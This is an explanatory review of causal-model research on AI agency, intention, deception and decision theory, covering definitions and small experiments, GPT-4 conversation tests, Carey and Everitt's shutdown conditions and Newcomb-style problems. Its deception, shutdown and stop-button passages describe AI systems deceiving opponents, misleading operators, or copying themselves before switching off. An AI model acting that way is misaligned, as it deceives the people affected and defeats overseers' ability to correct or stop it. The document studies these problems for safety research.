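By Kenton and colleagues' definition, a thermostat alone is not an agent, although it seems to pursue a temperature. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known that the heater would cool the room.

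The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent, because it would produce a different policy in a different environment. The trained policy generally isn't one, because it no longer changes. Kenton and colleagues accept this result as an insight into how simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. It is still awkward for a theory meant to help with safety, since the deployed system is often the trained policy. It also means that whether something counts as an agent depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Later researchers proposed measures that allow for degrees of goal-directedness.

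### What the new diagrams corrected

The experiments exposed a gap in the group's earlier work. In Everitt and colleagues' diagram of the safer recommender, whose reward is the clicks that a separate model predicts, no path leads from the recommendations through the influenced opinions to the reward. Kenton and colleagues point out that if engineers train the separate model on past clicks, a change in how users react to recommendations will change its predictions and therefore the recommender's policy. The system then adapts to the way it influences people, even though the original diagram rules out an incentive to do so. Everitt and colleagues probably had another way of obtaining the predictions in mind, but their diagram fits both methods.

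Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical tests are reliable only if no mechanism other than a decision rule depends on another mechanism. They consider this assumption reasonable in many cases, but the 2021 theorems had not drawn attention to it.

A second correction addresses a doubt that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised privately in 2019. In an *actor-critic* system, the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses actions using those predictions. A diagram that treats only the critic as an agent wrongly implies that the system has no incentive to influence its environment or its reward. The discovery procedure finds two agents, so the single-agent tests do not apply. A coarser diagram that treats the whole system as one agent does show the incentive. The agents that the procedure finds can therefore depend on which variables the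 modeller includes.

### Interventions before and after agents choose

Mechanism variables come from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023). A *structural causal game* is a structural causal influence model with several agents. In these games, the effect of an intervention depends on whether the agents know about it when they choose their policies.

In Hammond and colleagues' example, a worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and decides whether to go to university. A firm's hiring system sees that decision, but not the worker's temperament, and decides whether to offer a job. The worker gains 5 from getting the job and loses 1 by going to university if hard-working, or 2 if lazy. The game has several *Nash equilibria*, combinations of policies in which no player could do better by changing only their own policy. In one, the worker never goes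 to university and the system always offers the job. The system may also have a rule of rejecting graduates, which doesn't lower the firm's payoff because there aren't any.

In a *post-policy* intervention, someone forces the worker to go to university, and the hiring system keeps its rule of rejecting graduates. The worker loses 1.5 on average by going and gets no job, so their expected utility is –1.5. In a *pre-policy* intervention, the firm knows in advance that every worker will have to go. A degree is then no evidence of temperament, so the system does best to hire graduates, and the worker's expected utility is 5 – 1.5 = 3.5. The difference of 5 arises because the hiring system could adapt only in the second case.

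Hammond and colleagues represent a post-policy intervention as a change to an object-level variable and a pre-policy intervention as a change to a mechanism variable. A game can have several equilibria, so the answer to a causal question is a set of values. In one example, forcing a worker to attend university after the policies are fixed can give values from –1.5 to 3.5, depending on the equilibrium and on how the system treats graduates.

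*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the distinction to cases in which each agent knows about some interventions but not others, and builds every such case from four basic types of intervention. A similar distinction applies to an AI system whose actions a person can override. If the system learns during training how the overriding works, it will generally do best to adapt its policy accordingly, whereas an unexpected override does not change its policy.

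### Intention

An instrumental control incentive concerns what an optimal agent could gain from its influence on a variable, whereas intention concerns the reasons for which a particular agent acted. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define an agent as intending an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would have made another action just as good. For example, if Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car, he intended to get the money, because he would have had no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get it anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still have started the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway.

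The formal version compares the agent's policy π with an alternative π̂ from a set of policies it could have followed. The agent intentionally causes certain outcomes if they belong to a set of outcomes for which

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U_{Y_π|W}].

Y is the set of variables concerned, and W specifies the noise settings in which each is held fixed. The right-hand side is the expected utility of the alternative policy when those variables, in those settings, keep the values they would have had under π. Y and the settings in W must be minimal, which excludes side effects such as the burnt car. The definition is cross-world, like that of an instrumental control incentive, because it combines the alternative policy with outcomes of the original one.

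Ward and colleagues apply the definition of intention to a recommender whose users prefer either comedy or drama, with equal probability. Users watch anything that matches their preference, and all of them watch addictive content. The system gets a utility of 1 when a user watches. Showing everyone addictive content earns 1. Showing everyone comedy would earn only 0.5, but it would also earn 1 if the drama lovers were certain to watch anyway. Under the definition, the system therefore intends the drama lovers to watch. This result depends on which alternative policies the comparison includes. If the only alternative were to give each user what they prefer, the definition would not identify this intention, because that policy earns 1 without any guarantee that the drama lovers will watch.

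The definition builds on *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), which defines an intention to influence a variable in much the same way. In that paper, however, an agent intends a particular outcome only if it is the best one possible under its policy. Ward and colleagues give a counterexample in which some users fall asleep with the app running, which gives the recommender its highest reward. On the earlier definition, the recommender intends only this outcome, which it cannot influence, and does not intend the viewing that it brings about with addictive content. Under the new definition, an agent can intend only what its decision causes in its own model of the world. Ward and colleagues also prove that intention has the same graphical test as an instrumental control incentive.

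The definition takes account of the agent's beliefs. In one example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis did not intend to kill the pedestrian, because he did not know who it was. Ward and colleagues clearly started from philosophers' work. They take this example from a literature that includes Roderick Chisholm and John Searle, both of whom they cite, and they also cite Elizabeth Anscombe and Michael Bratman on intention.

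A harder case, from the legal theory that they also use, is someone who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on it. The passengers' deaths are a side effect, so under this definition the bomber does not intend them. Ward and colleagues adopt the researcher Hal Ashton's list of requirements for a definition of intent in algorithms, but Ashton wanted such deaths to count as indirectly intended. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their definition covers only direct intent. A regulator who used it alone would miss harms that a system foresees and accepts.

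### Testing intention in trained systems

Nobody can easily read a system's model of the world, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. Let Γ(M) be the policy that a system adopts in model M. The system intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome changes its policy:

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M_{Y_π|W}).

The two definitions agree if the system adopts an optimal policy after every possible intervention and keeps its original policy over an alternative only when the original is strictly better.

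Ward and colleagues first apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. In one experiment, the coin was always at the far right of the level during training. When researchers later put the coin in front of the trained system, it ignored the coin and ran to the end. Guaranteeing the coin did not change the system's behaviour, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for running right. A second system, trained with coins in many places, changed course to collect them, and Ward and colleagues conclude that it intended to get the coin. A complete test would have to check every combination of outcomes, which they say is infeasible.

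Ward and colleagues then tested GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call the emergency services and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended aspirin. The researchers take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to make the user seek help. In another test, they instructed it to make the user say "banana" once. It dropped hints, stopped when the user said the word, and carried on when the user said "apple" instead. When they added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey".

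These results are demonstrations, with a single conversation for each condition and no success rates. Ward and colleagues judged for themselves whether the meaning of a reply had changed.

The definition gave a questionable result for one conversation. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but it refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Guaranteeing the outcome in this way changed GPT-4's behaviour, so by the test it had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations, and the conversation alone cannot show which is right. GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, in which case it resembles Louis. Or it may have recognised them from the start, and the new wording may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. In that case, they say,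 the intention may have been real.

GPT-4 had also finished training, so by the reasoning about frozen policies it would not normally count as an agent. Ward and colleagues reply that language models adapt to the contents of a prompt, and they call GPT-4 "arguably" close to optimal across many tasks. Whether GPT-4 is an agent then depends on how well it adapts to new information during a conversation, so the answer could differ between models, or between tasks for the same model.

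### Deception

In 2023 Ward, Francesca Toni, Francesco Belardinelli and Everitt had already combined belief and intention into a definition of deception, in a paper called *Honesty Is the Best Policy*. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it and try it out. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if three conditions hold:

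- S intentionally causes T's decision.
- T has a false belief about φ.
- S does not believe φ.

The definition of belief is also behavioural. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. Sahbane and colleagues credit the underlying idea of deception to the philosopher James Mahon's encyclopedia entry on lying and deception, which defines deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver does not believe to be true.

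Their example is a war game between two agents, S and T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S chooses to defend or retreat. T sees this choice and then decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if S is weak. S gets 2 if T doesn't attack, and another 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. In equilibrium, S always defends, and T attacks only if S retreats. S's expected payoff is then 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9, compared with 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 if it honestly retreated when weak.

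When S is weak, T holds back just as it would if it had seen that S was strong, so T falsely believes that S is strong. If T were certain not to attack, S could retreat when weak and expect 3, so S intends T not to attack. S does not believe that it is strong, so all three conditions hold and S deceives T.

The third condition holds, but for an odd reason. S would defend whether it was strong or weak, so by the behavioural test it has no belief about its own strength, even though it can see whether it is strong. The test works only when a belief affects the choice. Under the definition, a lie also doesn't count as deception if it leaves the listener's decision unchanged. The definition requires S to intend T's decision, whereas Mahon's account requires S to intend T's false belief.

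Sahbane and colleagues used the definition in two methods for training S to be honest. The first, a path-specific objective, removed S's influence on T during training. The second, a *shield*, checked each candidate policy for deception in every possible setting and rejected any that failed. Both methods produced the best honest policy in the war game. In a second game, S could earn utility only by influencing T, so the path-specific objective left S with nothing to learn, while the shield again found the best honest policy. Both games are very small. The shield needs a safe policy to start from, and checking every setting may be impossible in a realistic game.

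Other researchers define deception without a causal model. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, call it the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of something other than the truth. Their definition does not require a test of what the system believes. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) bases its definition on signalling theory, which biologists use to study deception in animals. Researchers have not settled on any of these definitions. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, report that 39% of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition, and that the three research communities behind those papers share no vocabulary. Separately, some researchers look for deception in a network's internal workings.

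### Three conditions for safe shutdown

While the definitions of agency, intention and deception describe what a system is doing, Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use causal models to specify what a system should do when a person may want to switch it off. They define *shutdown instructability*, a version of corrigibility (a system's openness to correction), by three conditions. *Obedience* means the system shuts down when the person tells it to. *Vigilance* means the person gives that instruction when letting the system continue would be harmful. *Caution* means shutting down is safe for the person.

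Obedience alone is not enough. A self-driving car that stops dead in the fast lane on command is obedient but not cautious. A system that obeys every instruction may still cause harm if it misleads its operator about what it is doing, because the operator sees no reason to give the instruction that would prevent the harm.

Caution and vigilance both refer to what is truly good for the person, so checking them exactly would require knowing the person's real utility function. Carey and Everitt say there are already methods meant to approximately satisfy both conditions without full knowledge of the person's values. Obedience does not depend on those values, but it does require the system to understand what shutdown is. For example, a program that starts a copy of itself elsewhere before switching off has obeyed only in a narrow sense. Carey and Everitt also define a weaker alternative, *shutdown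 alignment*, which needs less human oversight but does less to preserve people's autonomy.

### Agents with limited memory and attention

The equivalence between the two definitions of intention and the correctness proof for the discovery procedure both assume that agents respond optimally. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, partly relax this assumption. They extend structural causal influence models to allow limits on what an agent can choose and inputs whose probabilities the modeller leaves open. Modellers can therefore build a large model by connecting smaller ones. In one example, a consumer decides how much to spend now and how much later. Only savings link the two periods, so a modeller can solve the second period first and use the result to solve the first.

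A *structural causal decision process* repeats such a model over time and discounts later utility. It does not assume that the agent forms its beliefs rationally, and it can represent memory as something the agent builds up at some loss of utility. Benthall and Lujan cite the work on deception as one use of the earlier framework, but their own examples come from economics and have only one agent. They do not say what would count as intention or deception in an agent that forgets or misjudges things.

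### Can anyone intervene on a goal?

All these definitions rely on interventions that are hard to carry out. In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland popularised the slogan "no causation without manipulation", meaning that it makes sense to call something a cause only if one could, at least in principle, manipulate it. A physical object such as a piece of cheese is easy to move, but it is less clear what it means to change a system's goal or policy and leave everything else as it was.

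Kenton and colleagues set themselves a similar requirement. They say it should be "fully clear" how to measure and intervene on each variable, since otherwise its causal relationships are ill-defined, and they extend this to mechanism variables. They do not cite Holland, and they present the requirement as practical advice for modellers. It is demanding because, as they note, measuring a mechanism exactly would require observing infinitely many rounds of the game after the agent had finished learning.

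The best reply is that designers routinely change objectives. A programmer can edit a reward function, train the system again and compare the results. Experimenters can also manipulate policies, for example by replacing the worker's choice about university with a lottery. So for a training process, the mechanism variables describe real procedures, and the experiments can take few resources in a simulation.

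The reply is weaker for the goal of a system that has already been trained. The first CoinRun system was rewarded for collecting coins but learned to run to the end of the level. Editing the reward intervenes on the training objective, which may differ from the goal the system acquires. Retraining may also change what the system knows and can do. It would then affect behaviour by routes that bypass the goal, so under Woodward's conditions it would not be an intervention on the goal alone. Prompts have the same problem. Adding "I already know how to make C-4" was supposed to guarantee an outcome, but it may also have given GPT-4 information about what it was translating.

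The thermostat also poses a problem for interventions, which have to come from outside the system. If the thermostat is an agent only together with its designers, then a designer who changes its target temperature is part of the agent, and the change may be the agent's own decision rather than an intervention.

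## Is a decision an intervention? The dispute among decision theorists

Solving an influence diagram means setting the decision to each possible value and comparing the results, which applies Pearl's do-operator to the agent's own choice. Philosophers had argued for decades about whether choices should be treated as interventions, and the dispute had reached alignment research by 2010, nine years before the first incentive papers.

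Under *causal decision theory*, an agent should make the decision d with the highest E[U | do(D = d)]. Under its main rival, *evidential decision theory*, the agent should instead maximize the ordinary conditional expectation E[U | D = d], which means choosing the decision that would be the best news about the outcome. The two theories agree if everything correlated with the decision is an effect of it.

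### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case on which decision theorists disagree comes from a 1969 paper by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) wrote *Functional Decision Theory* at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for theoretical work on alignment. Their version of the case has a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. The predictor put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. She has left by the time the agent chooses.

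Evidential decision theory compares

E[U | only B] = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

E[U | both] = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

It recommends taking only box B, and it would do so for any predictor who is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Causal decision theory cuts the choice off from the disposition that the predictor studied. If p is the agent's probability that box B is full, then p stays the same whichever choice the agent considers:

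E[U | do(only B)] = p × $1,000,000

E[U | do(both)] = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

For every value of p, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only box B. But the predictor can follow this reasoning, so agents who rely on it usually find box B empty and leave with $1,000, while those who take only box B usually leave with $1 million.

Causal decision theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrational people. When the agent chooses, the million is either in box B or not, and leaving $1,000 behind cannot change that. They compare the case to an imaginary world in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer. Giving up smoking to avoid cancer in that world would be like holding a barometer needle away from "low" to prevent a storm. They think people who take only box B make the same mistake.

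### What the cut leaves out

The objection to causal decision theory has four premises:

1. Causal decision theory evaluates a choice as do(D = d).
2. That operation cuts the choice off from its causes and leaves everything that is not downstream of it unchanged.
3. An agent's choice is the output of an algorithm, whether it runs on a brain or a computer, and others may predict that output or run a copy of the algorithm.
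4. Had the algorithm's output been different, an accurate prediction or a copy's output would have been different as well.

If all four premises are true, the cut removes a real dependence. The agent then compares outcomes in which its algorithm produces one choice and an accurate model of that algorithm produces another. A causal decision theorist can accept that the choice and the prediction are correlated, but denies that the agent should take the correlation into account when choosing. The third premise is more plausible for software than for people, because anyone who has a program can copy it and run it in advance.

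Yudkowsky and Soares press the objection with an old story in which Death, who predicts people perfectly, meets a traveller in Damascus and promises to come for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo, which costs $1,000, and survival is worth $1,000,000 to her. Since Death will be wherever she goes, she might as well save the $1,000. Causal decision theory gives her no stable advice, because while she expects to stay, she calculates that Death will be in Damascus and that fleeing would save her, but once she expects to flee, staying looks better. The philosopher James Joyce has a procedure that stops this loop when she assigns a probability of 50.05% to staying, but she still treats her location and Death's as independent.

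Someone then offers her, for $1, a random coin that Death cannot predict. Using it would give her a 50% chance of survival. She declines, because by her calculation she already has roughly that chance. This is harder to defend than taking both boxes, because she believes she will certainly die without the coin.

### Philosophers on choices and interventions

In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek argued that much of the quarrel was misplaced. Both camps can tell an agent to maximise conditional expected utility, provided they specify whether the agent conditions on the action itself or on a separate event that brings the action about.

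In the smoking case, this means adding a variable I, the intervention to smoke, whose only arrow leads to smoking. The arrows from I and from the lesion both point into smoking, so the path between I and cancer is blocked and learning I gives no evidence about cancer. An agent who conditions on I gets the causal theorist's advice, while one who conditions on smoking gets the evidential theorist's. Stern (2019) points out in *Decision and Intervention* that Glymour and Meek don't say whether agents should see their own decisions as interventions.

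In *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, Hitchcock revisited the proposal in 2016 and extended it to people who consult crystal balls or travel in time. These cases are awkward because the agent already has evidence about the results of the choice. Suppose that smoking and an unrelated gene can each cause a cough, and a reliable oracle has told someone that she will cough. Her decision not to smoke is then evidence that she has the gene, even if it is an intervention. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern made the general point that evidence about something a choice can affect can make an intervention informative about things it does not cause. In *An Interventionist’s Guide to Exotic Choice*, he proposed a new rule for updating on this kind of evidence and a different conception of choice that goes back to Frank Ramsey.

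Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, raises the more basic doubt that a suitable intervention may not exist. If the agent's disposition fully determines the choice, and the predictor errs only because she has an imperfect view of that disposition, no independent cause remains to serve as I. The agent still has a decision to make, as a robot would. Even if such a cause exists, it may be unsuitable for evaluating the agent's options. Random electrical fluctuations in the agent's muscles would technically qualify as interventions, but nobody should decide whether to take one box by asking what would follow from a muscle twitch.

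Schwarz's remaining objection, which he credits to Stern, concerns agents who don't know which causal model is true. Suppose two models are equally likely. In one, an intervention and a good outcome each have a probability of 0.9, and in the other each has a probability of 0.1. In both models they are independent. Learning that the intervention has taken place raises the probability of the first model from 0.5 to 0.9, so the probability of the good outcome rises from 0.5 to

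0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

The agent would then intervene for the sake of an outcome it is certain the intervention cannot affect. The solution, which the philosophers David Lewis and Brian Skyrms proposed in the early 1980s, is to weight each model by the probability the agent gives it before choosing. In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is full in one model and empty in the other. Taking both boxes is better in each model, and the calculation no longer needs an intervention.

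Schwarz's result means that the objection to causal decision theory applies to any theory that holds the contents of the box fixed while the choice varies, not only to those that use Pearl's causal models. Yudkowsky and Soares say much the same in a footnote, explaining that their argument uses the graphs only to represent choice and prediction as independent.

Huw Price, whose earlier theory of causation Woodward had criticised for its appeal to free action, asks where that independence comes from. *“Click!” Bait for Causalists* (Price and Liu, 2018) uses an example from the philosopher Michael Dummett. A man finds that an envelope never contains a bill if he says "Click!" before opening it. The pattern holds for months, and he can find no ordinary explanation. If saying the word cost him twopence, a causal decision theorist would tell him to save his money, because the bill is already either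 in the envelope or not.

Price and Liu ask why the theorist is so sure that saying "Click!" does not cause the absence of a bill. If she defines causation without mentioning rational choice, for example by requiring causes to come before their effects, she has to explain why rational people should always respect that requirement, even when ignoring it reliably leaves them better off. If she instead defines causes as whatever it makes sense to use as means to an end, she cannot appeal to the causal facts to show that saying "Click!" is irrational, because those facts depend on whether saying it is rational.

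Price prefers the second option, on which beliefs about causes derive from deliberation. On this view, not every correlation is causal. People who give up smoking to escape the lesion's effects get cancer as often as other people and lose the pleasure of smoking, so the strategy fails by anyone's standard. But people who take only box B do get rich, and on Price's view they may say their choice causes the money to be there. If he is right, drawing a causal graph of Newcomb's problem cannot settle the dispute, because the dispute is about whether the graph should have an arrow from the choice to the prediction.

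MIRI's researchers knew this literature. The reference list of *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) includes Price's 1986 article "Against Causal Decision Theory". Yudkowsky and Soares take their main cases from Nozick, Skyrms, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper, and they name several philosophers with similar ideas, including Wolfgang Spohn and Christopher Meacham. They cite Pearl for the surgery on the graph.

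### Moving the cut to the algorithm

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, kept Pearl's surgery but applied it to a variable he added to the causal network, the output of the abstract computation that produces the agent's decision. He added variables for the outputs of other computations too. For example, if two calculators on opposite sides of the world both compute 6288 + 1048, someone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows the same number, although no signal passes between them. A variable for the sum, with an arrow to each display, represents this connection.

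*Decision theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a choice of three places to cut the graph: the physical action, the agent's "innards" or the output of its algorithm. Cutting at the innards also leads to taking only box B, because the innards determine both the agent's choice and what the predictor sees when she scans them.

*Functional decision theory* is a later version of Yudkowsky's proposal. If P stands for the agent's beliefs and G for its graph, the agent chooses the d that maximises

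E[U | do(FDT(P, G) = d)],

where FDT(P, G) is the output of the decision procedure itself. In Newcomb's problem, arrows lead from this variable to both the choice and the prediction. Setting it to "only B" makes the box full with probability 0.99, and setting it to "both" makes it full with probability 0.01, so the agent compares $990,000 with $11,000 and takes only box B.

Functional decision theory can disagree with evidential decision theory. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion does not run anyone's decision procedure, so the graph has no arrow from the procedure's output to cancer, and the agent smokes. The difference is clearer in another case. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites that would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor sends her a letter if exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and she will pay the predictor $1,000 on reading the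 letter, or there are termites and she will not pay. Once she has the letter, paying implies that there are no termites, so an evidential decision-maker pays. A functional decision-maker refuses, because her procedure's output affects whether the letter arrives but not whether the house has termites.

Other recommendations are harder to accept. According to functional decision theory, the agent should still leave the $1,000 even if both boxes are transparent and it can see the million in box B. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this by comparing it to a promise. A hitchhiker stranded in the desert will get a lift only if the driver, who is very good at detecting lies, believes that he will pay her on reaching the city, so someone who would not pay once safe gets left behind. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a predictor could penalise any theory, including theirs, by rewarding people for using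 a different one. They claim that functional decision theory does best in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand, but they have no precise definition of fairness.

### What if a fixed algorithm had given another answer?

The larger difficulty is how to draw the graph. If an algorithm outputs "only B" for a given input, that output is a mathematical fact. Asking what would have happened if it had output "both" poses a *logical counterfactual*, a question about what would be true if a fixed algorithm gave an output that it does not give. This is like asking what else would be true if 6288 + 1048 were 3159.

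Experiments can help with ordinary causal graphs because people can move a barometer's needle and see what else changes, but nobody can make a fixed function return a different value. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore assume that someone gives the agent a graph with the right logical arrows. They say it is unclear how to construct such a graph, or even whether Pearl's framework can accommodate one, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They take some comfort from mathematicians' ability to reason sensibly about conjectures that may turn out to be impossible.

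An agent cannot work out by logic alone what would follow from each choice, as an example in the forum post *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* shows. The agent knows that it always picks the best option and that one option is worth 7. It considers another option, worth 6, and reasons that if it chose that option, the option would have to be worth at least 7. The inference is valid but useless. Surgery avoids it by deleting the rule that normally determines the choice before asking what follows from the choice.

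In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks why the agent has to suppose anything impossible. It could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who takes both boxes, which is possible because such agents exist. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a related idea, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function, but they rejected it because the predictor models the function that the agent actually uses. The agent would still have to imagine that function behaving differently. Schwarz's version would work for a predictor who examines the agent, since the predictor would have found a different kind of agent. It would work less well for an identical program far away, which would stay the same even if the agent were different.

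Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that these puzzles arise for any agent that is part of the world it reasons about, not only for agents who meet perfect predictors. They contrast Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, an *embedded agent* who lives inside her environment and is made of the same parts. Alexei can treat the game as a function from button presses to pictures, consider each press in turn, and choose the best. Emmy's choice is one more fact about her environment, and she may be able to work it out in advance. If she is certain that she will not do something, the probability of any result given that she does it is 0/0.

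Demski and Garrabrant show how badly this can go when an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent is a program that knows its own code. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y", with x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. Let P be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". The argument then runs as follows:

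1. Suppose that P has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the 5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent takes the 5 and gets 5.
3. The second half is true as well, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true, and the agent does not take the 10.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true, and the agent can prove this much.
5. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P" can also prove P.

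The agent therefore finds its proof and takes the $5. It rejects the $10 because of a statement about the $10, but that statement is true only because the agent rejects the $10. Further reasoning will not correct the mistake.

Being uncertain about its own behaviour does not necessarily help the agent. Suppose it almost always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It will take turning right as evidence that its circuits are damaged, and it may keep turning left for that reason. Forcing the agent to try each action at random now and then gives it real evidence, but that evidence is sometimes misleading. A security guard whose employer can read her source code might get away with a single random theft, but a policy of stealing would have kept her from getting the job.

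Demski and Garrabrant don't expect intelligent machines to fail at picking the larger bill. They use the example to show that nobody can yet say what an agent like Emmy does when she considers an alternative. People who describe a decision problem from the outside avoid the question, because they have already divided the world into an agent and everything else, which Demski and Garrabrant call "most of the work". A causal influence diagram makes the same division. That does little harm when a designer uses one to analyse a system, but it becomes a problem if the system is meant to find its own decision node in a model of the world. (Garrabrant later proposed an alternative to Pearl's graphs, called factored sets.)

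### Christiano's case for conditioning

Paul Christiano thinks that an agent can do without surgery. He argues that causal structure matters to a decision only through the conditional independences it implies, the facts about which variables stop being informative once one knows others. He claims that evidential and causal decision theory give the same advice under two conditions:

- The agent's beliefs satisfy every conditional independence implied by the causal diagram, which has to include the agent and the computation that produces its decision.
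- The agent conditions on "I make decision X after receiving inputs Z", where Z covers everything that feeds into the decision, and not merely on "I make decision X".

Someone who decides to push the barometer's needle knows what went into that decision, and air pressure wasn't part of it. Given this knowledge, pushing the needle gives no evidence about the weather, so conditioning gives the same chance of a storm as do(X = 1). Similarly, a smoker who already knows how much she likes smoking learns nothing more about the lesion from deciding to smoke. But the method requires the agent to have access to the inputs to its decision. If the lesion influences the smoker by a route she cannot detect, she cannot condition on that influence.

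Newcomb's problem still divides the theories. The choice and the prediction depend on the same logical fact about the agent's algorithm, and Christiano accepts that fact as a cause of both. He says his treatment of causality is essentially that of Yudkowsky's manuscript. But Yudkowsky needs a rule for operating on logical variables, while Christiano relies on the agent's beliefs about them. Christiano also holds that people developed the concept of causality to make decisions, a view close to Price's, though he credits Yudkowsky.

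Ilya Shpitser, who studies causal inference, objected that causal and statistical graphs are fundamentally different objects, and that no decision theory in practical use puts the agent inside the graph in this way. The graphs A → B → C and A ← B ← C express the same statistical beliefs but different causal ones. Christiano answered that the difference shows up statistically once the decision, D, is part of the graph, because D is informative about C in D → A → B → C but not in D → A ← B ← C. He answered the second objection by saying that nearly all philosophical discussion of the two theories involves beliefs about how the agent comes to decide.

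Christiano's answer works for choosing an action, but it does not recover the whole causal graph. Everitt and colleagues' two models of D, W and U would still look alike to the agent, although only one of them contains an incentive to control W.

Shpitser also had a practical complaint, which he set out in another forum discussion. Doctors randomly give some patients an HIV drug. Later they measure the patients' health and use the result to decide who gets the drug next. In the records, patients who received it both times die more often than patients who never did. To find out whether the drug helps, one has to average over the intermediate health measurement w:

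P(death | do(a₀, a₁)) = Σ_w P(death | a₀, w, a₁) P(w | a₀),

where a₀ and a₁ are the two treatment decisions. The formula rests on causal assumptions that the records do not contain.

His opponent replied that the records describe past patients, whereas a doctor should condition on "I give this patient the drug", which is a different event. Shpitser answered that if this event obeys the rules for do(x), then it is the same as do(x). Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, agrees that the theories no longer differ if evidential decision theorists may justify their probabilities in any way they like. He adds that evidential decision theorists also struggle with some ordinary cases in which the best act is plainly one that will not influence the desired outcome, because their theory never recommends an act that the agent considers irrelevant to that outcome.

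Christiano has a strong case that a well-informed agent can decide by conditioning. His case that this makes causal assumptions unnecessary is weaker, because the agent may need those assumptions to become well informed. Shpitser preferred to extend causal decision theory to express links between decisions, which is how he understood Yudkowsky's project.

### Holtman's diagrams as specifications

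The independent researcher Koen Holtman thinks the objection from embedded agents rests on a misunderstanding of what a diagram is for. A mathematical model can be a theory of how something behaves or a specification of how it should behave. Suppose a model of a dice game gives the score as the sum of two dice, and a player throws two ones but records 12. If the model is a theory of the game, the result refutes it, but if it specifies the rules, the player has made a mistake.

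Critics point out that a standard diagram gives the agent a fixed policy function, although a real machine might alter its own code. The diagram is false as a theory of such a machine, but it can also be read as a specification that requires engineers to build hardware in which the function cannot change. Holtman accepts that they have to find a way to do this.

His method, *counterfactual planning*, uses two diagrams. The *learning world* represents the real machine and its environment. It contains the state of the environment at each step, the machine's actions and a growing record of observations. A learning system turns the record into a function L that predicts the next state. The *planning world* is a model that the machine constructs at each step. It starts from the current state, uses L to predict the results of different actions and assigns rewards to those results. The machine finds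 the best action in the planning world and performs it in the real one.

Since these are separate diagrams, a designer can make the planning world differ from reality. Holtman's simplest example is an agent that acts indefinitely but whose planning world ends after N steps, so it never starts a plan whose rewards come only after those N steps. Other designs aim to remove the agent's direct incentive to keep people from pressing its stop button, though Holtman warns that indirect incentives can remain.

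Holtman builds on the causal influence diagrams of Everitt and colleagues, and uses them to define whole agents as well as to analyse incentives. He observes that much of the alignment community's work on counterfactuals did not engage directly with Pearl, whose system he regards as standard in machine learning. His own agents never use a learned model of themselves when they plan. His answer to the worry that a machine may get dangerously confused when it reasons about itself is that nobody should build one that does so in the wrong way.

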